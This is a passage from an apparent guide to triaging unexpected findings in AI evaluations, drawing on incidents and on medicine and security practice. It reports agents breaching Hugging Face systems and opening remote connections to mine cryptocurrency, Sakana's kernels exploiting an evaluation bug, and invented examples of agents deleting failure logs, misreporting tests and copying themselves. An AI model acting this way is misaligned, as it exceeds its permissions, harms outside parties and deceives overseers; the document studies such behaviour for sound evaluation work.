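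Hugging Face, meanwhile, had to investigate without knowing whose agents these were. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Its report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July.

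A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the active runs. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, which is how the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

By the dates in OpenAI's report, nine days passed before the company told Hugging Face, from 11 to 20 July, though Tom's Hardware counts ten. Eight of those nine days passed before the alert. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day.

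Anthropic's delay was longer. At least 85 days passed between the earliest April run and its discovery. The company contacted those affected three days later and published three days after that. In September 2026, Google confirmed events from May, three to five months earlier, but the confirmation does not show when Google first knew or whom it told privately. In the two cases with full dates, most of the delay came before anyone had recognised the problem, so reading transcripts and alerts sooner would have saved far more time than writing notices faster.

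### Publishing before the explanation is ready

Anthropic says that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. It could have waited until September and published one account with a better explanation. The strongest reason not to wait is that early disclosure can prompt other developers to check their own evaluations. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later. If OpenAI had held everything back for its technical report of 26 August, Anthropic might have started 36 days later than it did, with its own evaluations still connected to the internet.

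Early accounts contain mistakes, but some parts are more reliable than others. Anthropic's September assessment at first said that the malicious software had been available for about 90 minutes and that the internal research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The corrections of 10 September changed these to less than an hour and one system. The hurried July account had been closer on both facts, giving roughly one hour and one company, but it made a large error about why the models acted.

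In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get solutions to the test. But according to noze, METR's investigation concluded that they were trying to find out how the scorer worked. The first account was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face was more cautious in its first notice. The company reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. On 27 July it published a detailed reconstruction, and it later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what part outside parties played. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty and that the account changed because of new evidence.

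An early explanation can do harm even after a correction. People who read in July that the failure was mainly operational may never have seen the September version. Companies also have an interest in the milder explanation, which makes a premature one harder to trust. They should therefore publish the facts quickly, list what is still unknown, and wait for tests before explaining the cause. In July, Anthropic could have written that Claude repeatedly said the systems were simulated, rather than that it believed they were, and that nobody had yet tested whether this was why it continued.

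## Testing whether the finding is real and what caused it

Once the team has stopped any harm and saved the records, it can test whether the behaviour happens again and look for its cause. In the invented log entry, R. Osei had three guesses about why `build.log` disappeared after three failed tests: the agent was tidying up, a script deleted the file, or the agent was hiding its failures.

### Six checks, from cheapest to dearest

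L. Marin, the colleague responsible for following up the deletion, could work through these checks:

1. Reread the raw transcript. This rules out a misreading by a person or a reviewer model, and takes about ten minutes. Marin looks for the deletion command in the model's own output, and for any instruction in the prompt to clean up. If the model never wrote such a command, a script probably deleted the file.
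2. Look for faults in the scorer and scaffold. This rules out many artefacts. The quickest way is a known-standard control, which here means feeding them something with a known result. Marin runs the task's scripts with no model attached and sees whether the log disappears. She also checks that the scorer passes a correct solution and fails an empty one.
3. Rerun the task unchanged. If the behaviour recurs, it was not a one-off accident, such as a crashed program or a stray file. A permanent fault in the setup will survive this check, because it affects every rerun in the same way.
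4. Rerun with one thing altered. This tests one suspected cause at a time. Marin makes the log record three passed tests instead of three failures. If the agent deletes it just as often, it is probably not hiding failures. If she also renamed the file, she would not know which change had mattered.
5. Try another model or another setup. If the same model deletes logs in a different scaffold, the original scaffold is not to blame. If every model deletes this log and no other, Marin should suspect the task.
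6. Ask someone who did not make the finding. This can expose mistakes that come from the finder's own assumptions. Marin gives a colleague the transcript without Osei's guesses and asks what happened. In the most thorough version, the colleague builds a separate test and measures the behaviour again, which is why this check comes last.

The order is only a guide, because the time a check takes matters less than that time relative to the chance that the check will expose a mistake. Suppose that rereading takes ten minutes and exposes a mistake in 20% of cases, while a set of reruns takes eight hours and exposes one in 50%. A team that stops at the first mistake spends 394 minutes on average if it rereads first, and 485 if it starts with the reruns. By the same reasoning, a quick question to a colleague can come before any rerun.

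### What a failed reproduction means

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the probability that it does not occur in a single run is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that it occurs in none of n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
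| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Ten clean reruns of a task, in which the behaviour never appears, are weak grounds for closing the entry, because a behaviour with a 5% rate would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time. Ten clean reruns rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 26%. For larger numbers of clean runs, three divided by the number of runs approximates this upper limit, so 59 clean runs rule out rates above about 5%.

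Suppose the team initially thinks the deletion is equally likely to be a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs or an accident that cannot recur. After ten reruns without a deletion, the team should still put the chance that it is a recurring behaviour at 37%. After 59 such reruns in total, that chance should be about 5%.

A failed reproduction is therefore evidence that the behaviour is rare under the conditions of the rerun. It does not show that the original event never happened, since the transcript and system records may prove that it did. A rare behaviour can still be a concern if the model is used heavily. If it occurs in 0.1% of jobs, a model that does a million jobs a month would show it about 1,000 times a month.

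The formula fails when runs are not independent. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and if the team has set it to zero, 59 reruns may be nearly identical. If the developer has changed the model since the original run, a rerun that doesn't reproduce the finding may only show that the new version behaves differently.

Restarting from a saved point in the transcript, as Anthropic did with its incidents, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the agent fails three tests in 10% of runs and then deletes the log in half of those. The overall rate is 5%, so the team needs 59 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once. If the team restarts each run from just after the third failure, the rate is 50% and five runs are enough. But the team cannot use those five runs to estimate how often an agent reaches the third failure.

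Finding out what affects a behaviour takes many more runs than seeing it again. A team needs about 80 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behaviour's rate from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 900 in each condition to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%. If it tests many alterations, it needs still more runs to avoid being misled by one that seems to matter by chance.

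### The firewall alerts during ROME's training

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes misbehaviour whose cause was unclear at first. The team built ROME, an open-source agent, and trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The misbehaviour appeared during this training, not in an evaluation, but the team still had to work out whether the model or the setup was responsible.

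Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took this for an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network rules or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

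The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team saw in the model logs for those episodes that the agent had made the tool calls that led to the traffic. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it. In the instance the team considers most striking, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer.

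Because the alerts recurred, a one-off glitch was unlikely, but an intruder or bad network rules could still have caused them. The matching times suggested that the agent was responsible, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the time such episodes were running. If they ran 10% of the time, five unrelated alerts would all fall within them by chance once in 100,000 cases, compared with 59% of cases if they ran 90% of the time. The team's software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so a match in time is weak evidence unless it also identifies the machine. The tool calls are better evidence because they connect the agent's own output to the traffic.

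If the team's account is accurate, the agent issued the commands even though the prompt did not request them. Readers cannot verify this, because the account includes no log extracts. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) notes that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to its requests for comment.

The team also does not report how often the problems occurred. It analysed its logs statistically and sorted the problems into three categories, but does not give the number of episodes in each. It does not describe any attempt to reproduce the behaviour.

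The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but its account does not show this either. A direct test would be to give the same tasks to the model from before that stage of training and compare how often the behaviour occurs. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects", which suggests that the actions served some other goal, but does not show how mining cryptocurrency would have helped the agent with its tasks.

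The cause might also have been a file the agent read. An agent that repairs software reads other people's files as well as its prompt, and one of them might have contained instructions or mining software. The team knew of this danger, because it later planted malicious files in practice tasks to make safety training data. Inspecting the files from the flagged episodes would show whether any malicious ones had been included by accident, but the account does not mention anyone doing this.

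The team reasonably suspected a security fault first, since misconfigured servers are far more common than agents that mine cryptocurrency. But it seems to have waited until the alerts recurred before comparing them with its training records. It could easily have looked up, on the first day, what the agent was doing at the time of the first alert.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy knew about most of these checks and had made many of them, but still published an artefact. OPERA detected neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, in a beam from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, about 730 km away. It was built mainly to study how neutrinos change from one type to another, but it could also time their journey.

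The original abstract of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The difference was only about 25 parts in a million of light's travel time, which is about 2.44 million nanoseconds. But it was six times the combined statistical and systematic uncertainty, far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

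After months of looking for an instrumental cause without finding one, the team made the result public in September 2011 and invited other physicists to examine it. The original beam came in long pulses, so the team couldn't tell when a particular neutrino had set out and had to infer the travel time statistically. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* describes how the team repeated the measurement that autumn with pulses only three nanoseconds long. The 20 neutrinos it selected still appeared to arrive early.

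The repeat, which used a new beam, ruled out an error in the statistical treatment of long pulses. But the equipment still had the same badly connected cable, as *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out, so the repeat could not rule out that fault.

OPERA's clock received a time signal from the surface through an 8.3 km optical fibre. In their corrected paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain that the team remeasured the delay in this fibre in December 2011, after the year's data collection had ended, and found it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012, the team had traced the difference to the cable, which let too little light reach the clock. The clock therefore registered the signal late, and the neutrinos got timestamps that were too early. When the team reconnected the cable properly, the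 delay returned to its old value.

The team had meanwhile discovered a second fault, an oscillator in the clock that ran slightly fast and made the neutrinos seem slower. If the team had corrected only the cable, the neutrinos would have appeared to arrive about 12 nanoseconds late. With both corrections, the original data gave a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty. A team that stops looking after it finds one fault may still get a wrong result.

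Two checks that did not rely solely on OPERA's clock supported this explanation. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, had its own timing system and had recorded seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam, all consistent with the speed of light. Particles produced by cosmic rays also sometimes passed through both OPERA and LVD, a third detector in the laboratory. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared the arrival times of 306 such particles between 2007 and 2012. OPERA's clock had shifted in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, so the fault was present when all the neutrino data were collected.

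In May 2012 the team measured the speed again with improved timing. Its second paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), reported a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, also consistent with the speed of light.

Remeasuring the fibre before publication would have caught the error. The original analysis used a measurement from before the cable problem began, although the team had arranged an independent check of another part of the timing system in 2011. The cosmic-ray particles could also have revealed the problem. About two a week crossed both detectors, and their time differences varied by about 74 nanoseconds. A year of these crossings would have given the average to within about 7 nanoseconds, precise enough to show a 73-nanosecond shift.

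### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The system starts from an operation in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and looks for a faster kernel that gives the same answer. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and speed-ups of 50 times or more for some operations. Sakana claimed speed-ups of up to 100 times in its announcement.

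Outsiders found the problem with Sakana's "AI CUDA Engineer" within days. According to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user found that Sakana's code ran three times slower, not faster. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed to a subtle bug and noted that two benchmark runs had given wildly different results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

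Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar exploit among the common ways to cheat on this benchmark. The kernel computes nothing, so it can look extremely fast, and it passes because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that already holds the correct answer.

Sakana could have caught this by testing its evaluation code with a kernel that does nothing. If that kernel had passed, the fault would have been obvious. Someone could also have read the few fastest kernels before the announcement, starting with any whose speed varied widely between runs.

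Calculating the fastest possible time would have helped too. Suppose a processor can move 3 gigabytes per millisecond, and an operation has to read and write a total of 6 gigabytes. No kernel that does all this work can finish in less than 2 milliseconds, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong.

Sakana's later research shows how much such errors can inflate an average. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks, but only 1.49 times without those that had exploitable flaws. In a set of 200 tasks, one false speed-up of 100 times raises the average by about 0.5. This was a new experiment, so its averages do not correct the median Sakana reported in February.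 Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha gave a preliminary estimate of 10% to 100% for the real gain.

OPERA's loose cable affected all its neutrinos in much the same way, so reading individual records more closely would not have revealed it. The fault in Sakana's evaluation affected only the kernels that exploited it, but Sakana's system tended to select those kernels because it was searching for the fastest ones. The system produced more than 17,000 kernels that passed its checks, or about 68 per task. If each kernel had an independent 1% chance of exploiting the fault, about half the tasks would contain at least one that did. When a system searches for high scores, its best results are therefore the ones to check first.

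False results can keep wasting other teams' time after the developer admits the error. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with Sakana's public archive on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers had to review Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, continuing until they accepted one or ran out.

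## Ranking what to follow up

The quick checks expose many misreadings and artefacts, but they usually leave more findings than a team has time to study. Medical imaging, genetics, drug safety and software security have the same problem and have written rules for it. Teams can't copy those rules directly, but the rules show what a ranking has to take into account. The ranking excludes findings that may be harming someone outside the test, because the team has already acted on them.

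### What a more thorough search costs

UK Biobank is a research project that recruited 500,000 British adults and set out to scan 100,000 of them. The scans are for research, but some show a tumour or a swollen artery. Doctors call these incidental findings. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of handling them in the first 1,000 people scanned.

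UK Biobank called a finding potentially serious if it suggested a condition that could seriously threaten a person's life span or substantially affect their quality of life or major body functions. It also listed examples in advance. It used two methods to look for such findings. In the first, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) looked only at the flagged images. In the second, radiologists reviewed every image. Neither group knew the other's opinions.

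| Number of people, out of 1,000 | Radiographer flagging | Radiologist review of every image |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a radiographer | 66 | Does not apply |
| Judged potentially serious by a radiologist | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 |

The full review found 16 more serious conditions, including three lung tumours. It also raised 145 more false alarms, or about nine for each extra serious diagnosis. Some of these false alarms did harm. Twelve people without a serious diagnosis had an invasive procedure or an operation, compared with 11 people with a serious diagnosis. Gibson and colleagues project that, for all 100,000 participants, full review would produce 2,100 serious diagnoses and 15,800 false alarms, while flagging would produce 500 serious diagnoses and 1,300 false alarms.

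UK Biobank chose flagging. Gibson and colleagues argue that a false alarm can leave a healthy person worse off, while a missed disease leaves the person no worse off than before the scan, and that nobody knows how much the earlier diagnoses help. The participants might have chosen differently, since 142 of the 145 who answered were glad to have been told. Their family doctors saw a net benefit in only 51 of 86 cases. Both methods may also have missed disease without anyone finding out, because nobody followed up the people whose scans looked clear.

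The type of scan helped predict which findings were serious. In the full review, findings from brain or heart scans proved serious in about one person in five, compared with 3 of 68 for body scans. An evaluation team that keeps similar counts for its own findings will learn which kinds to check first.

### Lists agreed in advance

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genes to explain one illness may discover a risk of another. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics proposed a list of genes in which laboratories should report such risks. The review *Secondary findings in hereditary cancer genes after germline genetic testing* gives the criteria for including a gene. People with a harmful variant must be very likely to develop the disease. The disease must have clear, recognisable features, and doctors must be able to do something useful before symptoms appear. Within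 the listed genes, laboratories report only variants that cause disease or probably do.

ACMG calls this a minimum list, and some laboratories report more. *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort* reports that the list grew from 56 genes in 2013 to 81 as of version 3.2.

With an agreed list, laboratories can count how often reportable findings occur. *Secondary findings in a large Pakistani cohort tested with whole genome sequencing* found them in 23 of 863 people (2.7%), and *ACMG-Recommended Actionable Secondary Findings from 1600 Clinical Exomes* found them in 86 of 1,600 people in Turkey (5.4%). The difference between these rates is hard to interpret because the studies used different versions of the list and different sequencing methods, but a laboratory can expect a rate of a few per cent. The Turkish study also found variants in 226 people that were not in ClinVar,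 a public database of genetic variants. Even with an agreed list of genes, laboratories still have to decide what to do about unfamiliar variants in those genes.

Geneticists also disagree about whether to search for secondary findings. According to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*, the European Society of Human Genetics opposes routine searching. A French society sorts genes into three classes by risk and actionability, and recommends routine reporting only for the most actionable class.

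No list can include a finding that nobody has imagined, so the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2013), in *Anticipate and Communicate*, divided incidental findings into two kinds. Anticipatable findings are those people already associate with the test, even if they are rare, while unanticipatable findings are those nobody could have foreseen with current knowledge. The commission wants researchers to plan for each anticipatable finding before they start. For unanticipatable findings, it asks only for a process for assessing their significance and consulting experts where necessary. It says researchers have no duty to look for extra findings.

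The commission expects some findings to change category as knowledge grows. Once a profession agrees that an anticipatable finding matters, practitioners may start to look for it deliberately. Reward hacking has also changed category, and anyone who runs a coding test in 2026 can anticipate it and decide beforehand how to respond to it.

### Sorting in stages

Drug regulators continue to receive reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. They call a report or study a signal if it suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and if the link is likely enough to justify checking. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out six steps:

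1. Detection. Staff search reports, studies and databases for possible signals.
2. Validation. They check whether the link is already known, how strong the evidence is and whether it matters clinically.
3. Confirmation. Within 30 days, a designated expert or national authority decides whether the European safety committee should examine the signal.
4. Analysis and prioritisation. The committee decides whether the signal needs a full assessment, and how soon.
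5. Assessment. Companies normally have two months to supply further data, and the committee has two more to assess it.
6. Recommendation. The committee may ask for a new warning or a further study, or conclude that nobody needs to act.

The later steps take most of the resources, so staff drop weak signals before then. New evidence can revive a dropped signal, because "refuted" means only that nobody can establish a causal link "at that point in time".

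Drug regulators rank a safety signal by how severe, reversible and preventable the reaction is. They also consider how many patients take the medicine, how often the reaction occurs and whether vulnerable people are exposed. They ask what would happen to patients who stopped the treatment, what alternatives exist and how far the authorities would probably have to intervene. A signal gets higher priority if it may apply to a whole class of medicines.

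The guideline allows special attention for signals that could cause public concern, such as those after a mass vaccination. Public concern is not evidence that a vaccine is dangerous, but a quick answer is useful either way, because even a false rumour can do harm if it leads people to refuse the vaccine.

Two arrangements keep urgent problems from waiting in this queue. A company has at most three working days to report an issue that cannot wait, and the agency asks companies not to fill this channel with lesser matters. Staff also use a list of inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*, these "designated medical events" receive attention whatever the statistical ranking suggests. (A 2025 regulation changed some of the companies' duties, and the agency has yet to revise the guideline to match. The steps and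 priority criteria above come from the 2017 text.)

### Severity and risk

Software companies learn of more security flaws than they can fix at once. Many organisations rank them using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity as a number. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to a category of response.

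The questions concern the risk to a particular organisation, which can differ greatly from the severity of the flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a developer whose product includes a flawed library but never uses the faulty part. The developer faces little risk, while the library's supplier wants to fix the flaw quickly.

The version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022), a different body from CAISI, has five questions:

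| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | No evidence; a public method exists; attackers are using it |
| Can an attacker reliably automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Partial; total |
| How much do essential services depend on the software? | Minimal; supporting; essential |
| How badly could people be harmed? | Minimal; material; irreversible |

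The analyst combines the last two answers into one rating of low, medium or high. The tree then has 36 paths, each ending in one of four outcomes. "Track" means that the organisation can fix the flaw in its normal updates, and "Track*" means that it should also watch the flaw more closely. "Attend" means that supervisors should be involved and the fix should come sooner. "Act" means that senior leaders should be involved and the flaw should be fixed as soon as possible. Only four paths end in "Act", and all of them require that attackers are already using the flaw.

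Suppose two flaws both rate high on the last two questions. The first gives an attacker total control, but nobody has exploited it and attackers can't automate it. The second gives only partial control, but attackers are already exploiting it automatically. CISA's tree puts the first in "Track*" and the second in "Act". Someone who looked only at technical impact would fix them in the opposite order.

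SSVC has its own weaknesses. Spring and colleagues presented their decision trees as a hypothesis for others to test. CISA gives analysts no "unknown" option and tells them to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which it acknowledges requires reliable historical evidence.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

An evaluation team can borrow several of these practices. It can plan for the findings it anticipates, drop weak findings before the most demanding checks, and keep a short list of behaviours to always examine, such as attempts to switch off monitoring. It can also ask who else is working on a problem. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, is less likely to take a case when the suppliers are already dealing with it.

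SSVC's questions need more changes, because many side findings have no attacker. A team could ask whether the behaviour has appeared in real use or only in tests, and whether it occurs without special prompting. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises users to adapt the decision process but keep the definitions of its questions fixed. A team that writes its own questions should also keep them fixed, so that it can compare old rankings with new ones.

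Medical rules usually concern a particular patient, who has preferences and can see a doctor. A side finding about a model may affect millions of users who know nothing about it, and it may be unclear who should act. The team therefore has to name a decision that the finding could change and the person who would make it. False alarms also do less harm when there is no patient. In UK Biobank they led to unnecessary operations, while a false alarm that stays inside an evaluation team mostly wastes working hours, so the team can pursue findings that are less likely to be real.

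AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the ACMG list, and they seldom know what share of a given type of finding turns out to be real. They can start to measure this by recording how likely they think each finding is to be real, and later recording whether it was. But developers replace models every few months, so the rates may go out of date before anyone has enough cases to rely on them.

### A ranking rule

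Without a list or base rates, a team has to make its own estimates. Four are enough for a simple rule:

Value per hour = chance that the finding is real × consequence if it is × chance that a check changes a decision ÷ hours for the check

The first estimate is the probability that the behaviour comes from the model rather than the test setup. The quick checks provide a starting point.

The consequence is the harm that would follow if the finding were real and nobody acted, measured in points. The points have to be proportional to the harm, so that 80 points is twice as bad as 40. An ordinary severity scale from 1 to 5 doesn't work because a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. One way to set the points is to give a familiar problem 10 points and ask how many such problems would be as bad as the new one.

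The third estimate is the chance that, if the finding is real, confirming it would lead somebody to act differently, for example by delaying a release or warning users. This resembles ACMG's requirement that a disease be actionable. The chance is close to zero if the developer has already withdrawn the model, however alarming the behaviour was.

An evaluation team deciding what to investigate has to consider how long each check will take, because its hours are fixed and a long check takes the place of several short ones. In CISA's decision tree, by contrast, the difficulty of fixing a flaw does not affect its priority, since a dangerous flaw is still dangerous if it is hard to fix.

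The rule counts only the benefit of confirming a finding. If a developer is already holding back a release because of a suspicion about the model, it would change its decision only if the suspicion proved false. The team should then rank the finding by the chance that it is false and the harm an unnecessary delay would cause.

### Six findings and 40 hours

In this invented example, a team has 40 hours to follow up six findings, listed here in order of severity. None of them affects anyone outside the test.

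| Finding | Consequence (points) | Chance it is real | Chance a check changes a decision | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to copy itself to another machine in the test network | 100 | 10% | 60% | 12 | 0.50 |
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests when the prompt does not look like a test | 80 | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0.60 |
| The agent reports passing tests that it never ran | 50 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 1.50 |
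| The agent deletes the log of its failures | 40 | 25% | 40% | 6 | 0.67 |
| The agent reads a file of answers left in its workspace | 20 | 75% | 80% | 4 | 3.00 |
| The agent insults the user in its code comments | 10 | 90% | 10% | 2 | 0.45 |

For the self-copying, the expected value of the check is 100 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 points. Dividing by 12 hours gives 0.50 points per hour.

A team that ranks by severity starts with the self-copying and the difference in refusals, which together take 32 hours. Only eight hours remain, too few for the 10-hour check on false test reports, so the team spends them on checking the deleted log and the insults. The total expected value of these four checks is 22.9 points.

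A team that ranks by value per hour starts with the answer file, then the false reports, the deleted log and the refusals. These four also take 40 hours, but have an expected value of 43 points. The largest gains come from the answer file and the false reports, which are only moderately serious but probably real and quick to check.

Suppose someone rereads the self-copying transcript and finds that the agent wrote the copy command itself. The team raises its estimate of the chance that the finding is real from 10% to 20%. Checking it now has an expected value of 1.00 point per hour, which moves it from fifth place to third. The 20-hour check on refusals no longer fits, so the team does the other five checks, which together take 34 hours and have an expected value of 43.9 points.

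The new evidence changed the plan, but the old plan would still have been worth 43 points. The choice between them hardly matters, so a long argument about whether the chance is 10% or 20% would waste time. Raising the chance for the deleted log from 25% to 50% doesn't change the plan, because the log stays in third place. A team can find which estimates deserve more thought by changing each one and checking whether the plan changes much.

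### How a ranking goes wrong

Vivid findings tend to get too much time. An agent that copies itself makes a better story than one that misreports its tests, and a worried reader may put the chance that the self-copying is real at 40% instead of 10%. That change alone would raise the self-copying check to 2.00 points per hour and move it to second place in the ranking.

A second ranker can catch some of these errors. The two people should make their estimates separately, from a plain description of what happened, and then discuss only the differences that would change the plan. In the UK Biobank study, two doctors separately classified the final diagnoses and agreed in 172 of 179 cases, or 96%. Most of the diagnoses were not serious, so agreement would have been high even by chance. If each doctor had labeled a random 12% of the cases serious, they would have agreed about 79% of the time.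 The doctors also had medical records, while people who rank side findings have to guess, so rankers should expect to disagree more often.

Under this rule, the team may never start its slow checks. The check on refusals is worth 0.60 points per hour, so the team will postpone it every week that brings 40 hours of quicker, more valuable work. The team could reserve some time for long checks, and with eight hours a week it would finish this one in the third week. If the quick checks displaced by the reserve are worth 1.50 points per hour, the team gives up about seven points a week by the rule's measure. The reserve can still be sensible, because the estimates are least reliable for behaviour that nobody has studied, and quick checks alone may never improve them.

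Every finding that the team sets aside also needs a review date. CERT/CC's lowest priority for software suppliers and users is "Defer", defined as "do not act at present", but CERT/CC suggests that many will want to resolve flaws at this level within perhaps 90 days. For an AI evaluation, a new model release or a second sighting is a good reason to review a finding earlier. If nothing has changed after two reviews, the team can close the entry and record why, so that the list stays short enough to read.

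Scores can also mislead by looking more precise than they are. The deleted log scores 0.67 and the difference in refusals scores 0.60, but their order would reverse if the deleted log's chance of being real were 22% instead of 25%, and nobody can estimate such a chance that finely. If each of the four estimates behind each score is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, there is only about a 52% chance that the deleted log belongs above the difference in refusals. Even for the first and last findings, which score 3.00 and 0.45, the chance that they are in the right order is only about 83%.

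A team should use the scores to sort findings into a few groups, such as those to check this week, those to check if time allows and those to set aside. SSVC, a method for prioritizing software vulnerabilities, also uses a small number of categories. The team should record the original estimates along with the group so that it can learn from its mistakes.

### Whether anyone can rank importance in advance

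Some researchers would object that a ranking is bound to miss the most important findings. Merton's strategic datum matters because it bears on a more general theory, which may not exist yet. Thomas had no reason to think cartilage was interesting when he first saw the rabbits' ears droop. The experiment with insecure code that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment also had a low priority at first. A rule that multiplies guesses made at the time would probably have ranked both near the bottom.

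The objection is right about findings like these, but a team with 40 hours still has to choose what to follow up. Without an explicit ranking, it will pursue whatever seems exciting or whatever the most senior person prefers, and it will have no record to learn from. The objection is a better argument for setting aside some hours to spend without regard to the ranking than for having no ranking.

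A team could spend four hours each week checking one finding drawn at random from those it has set aside, which makes about 50 checks a year. If 2% of the set-aside findings are important, the team has about a 64% chance of checking at least one important finding in that year. If all 50 seem unimportant, the share of important findings is probably below 6%, though it could be higher because a four-hour check will not always reveal that a finding is important.

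Random checks also test the ranking. In UK Biobank, radiologists reviewed even the scans that radiographers had not flagged. Without that review, UK Biobank would not have learned how much the flagging missed. If randomly chosen findings prove important as often as highly ranked ones, the ranking is no better than chance, and the team should stop spending time on it.

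## Correcting the score the evaluation was meant to produce

Even if a team decides that a side finding isn't worth studying, it still has to deal with the finding's effect on the score. Suppose an agent passes some tasks by copying answers left in its workspace. The team may have nothing more to learn from this, but the agent's pass rate now reflects both its skill at the tasks and its use of leaked answers.

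The team can count the affected runs as failures, discard them, count them as successes, repair the tasks and run them again, or withdraw the score. The first three options involve guessing how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

### One hundred runs under three rules

In an invented evaluation, an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, 12 of them by cheating. That leaves 48 honest passes and 40 failures.

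| Treatment of the 12 runs | Calculation | Score | What it assumes about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | The agent would have passed all 12 |
| Discard | 48 ÷ 88 | 54.5% | The agent would have passed as often as in its other runs |
| Count as failures | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% | The agent would have failed all 12 |

The corrected score is (48 + 12q) ÷ 100, where q is the share of the 12 runs that the agent would have passed without cheating. The three rules set q to 1, 0.545 and 0. If the team has found all the cheating, the score lies between 48% and 60%.

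With 100 runs, chance alone makes the pass rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, this uncertainty would shrink to about one point, but the highest and lowest scores would still be 12 points apart.

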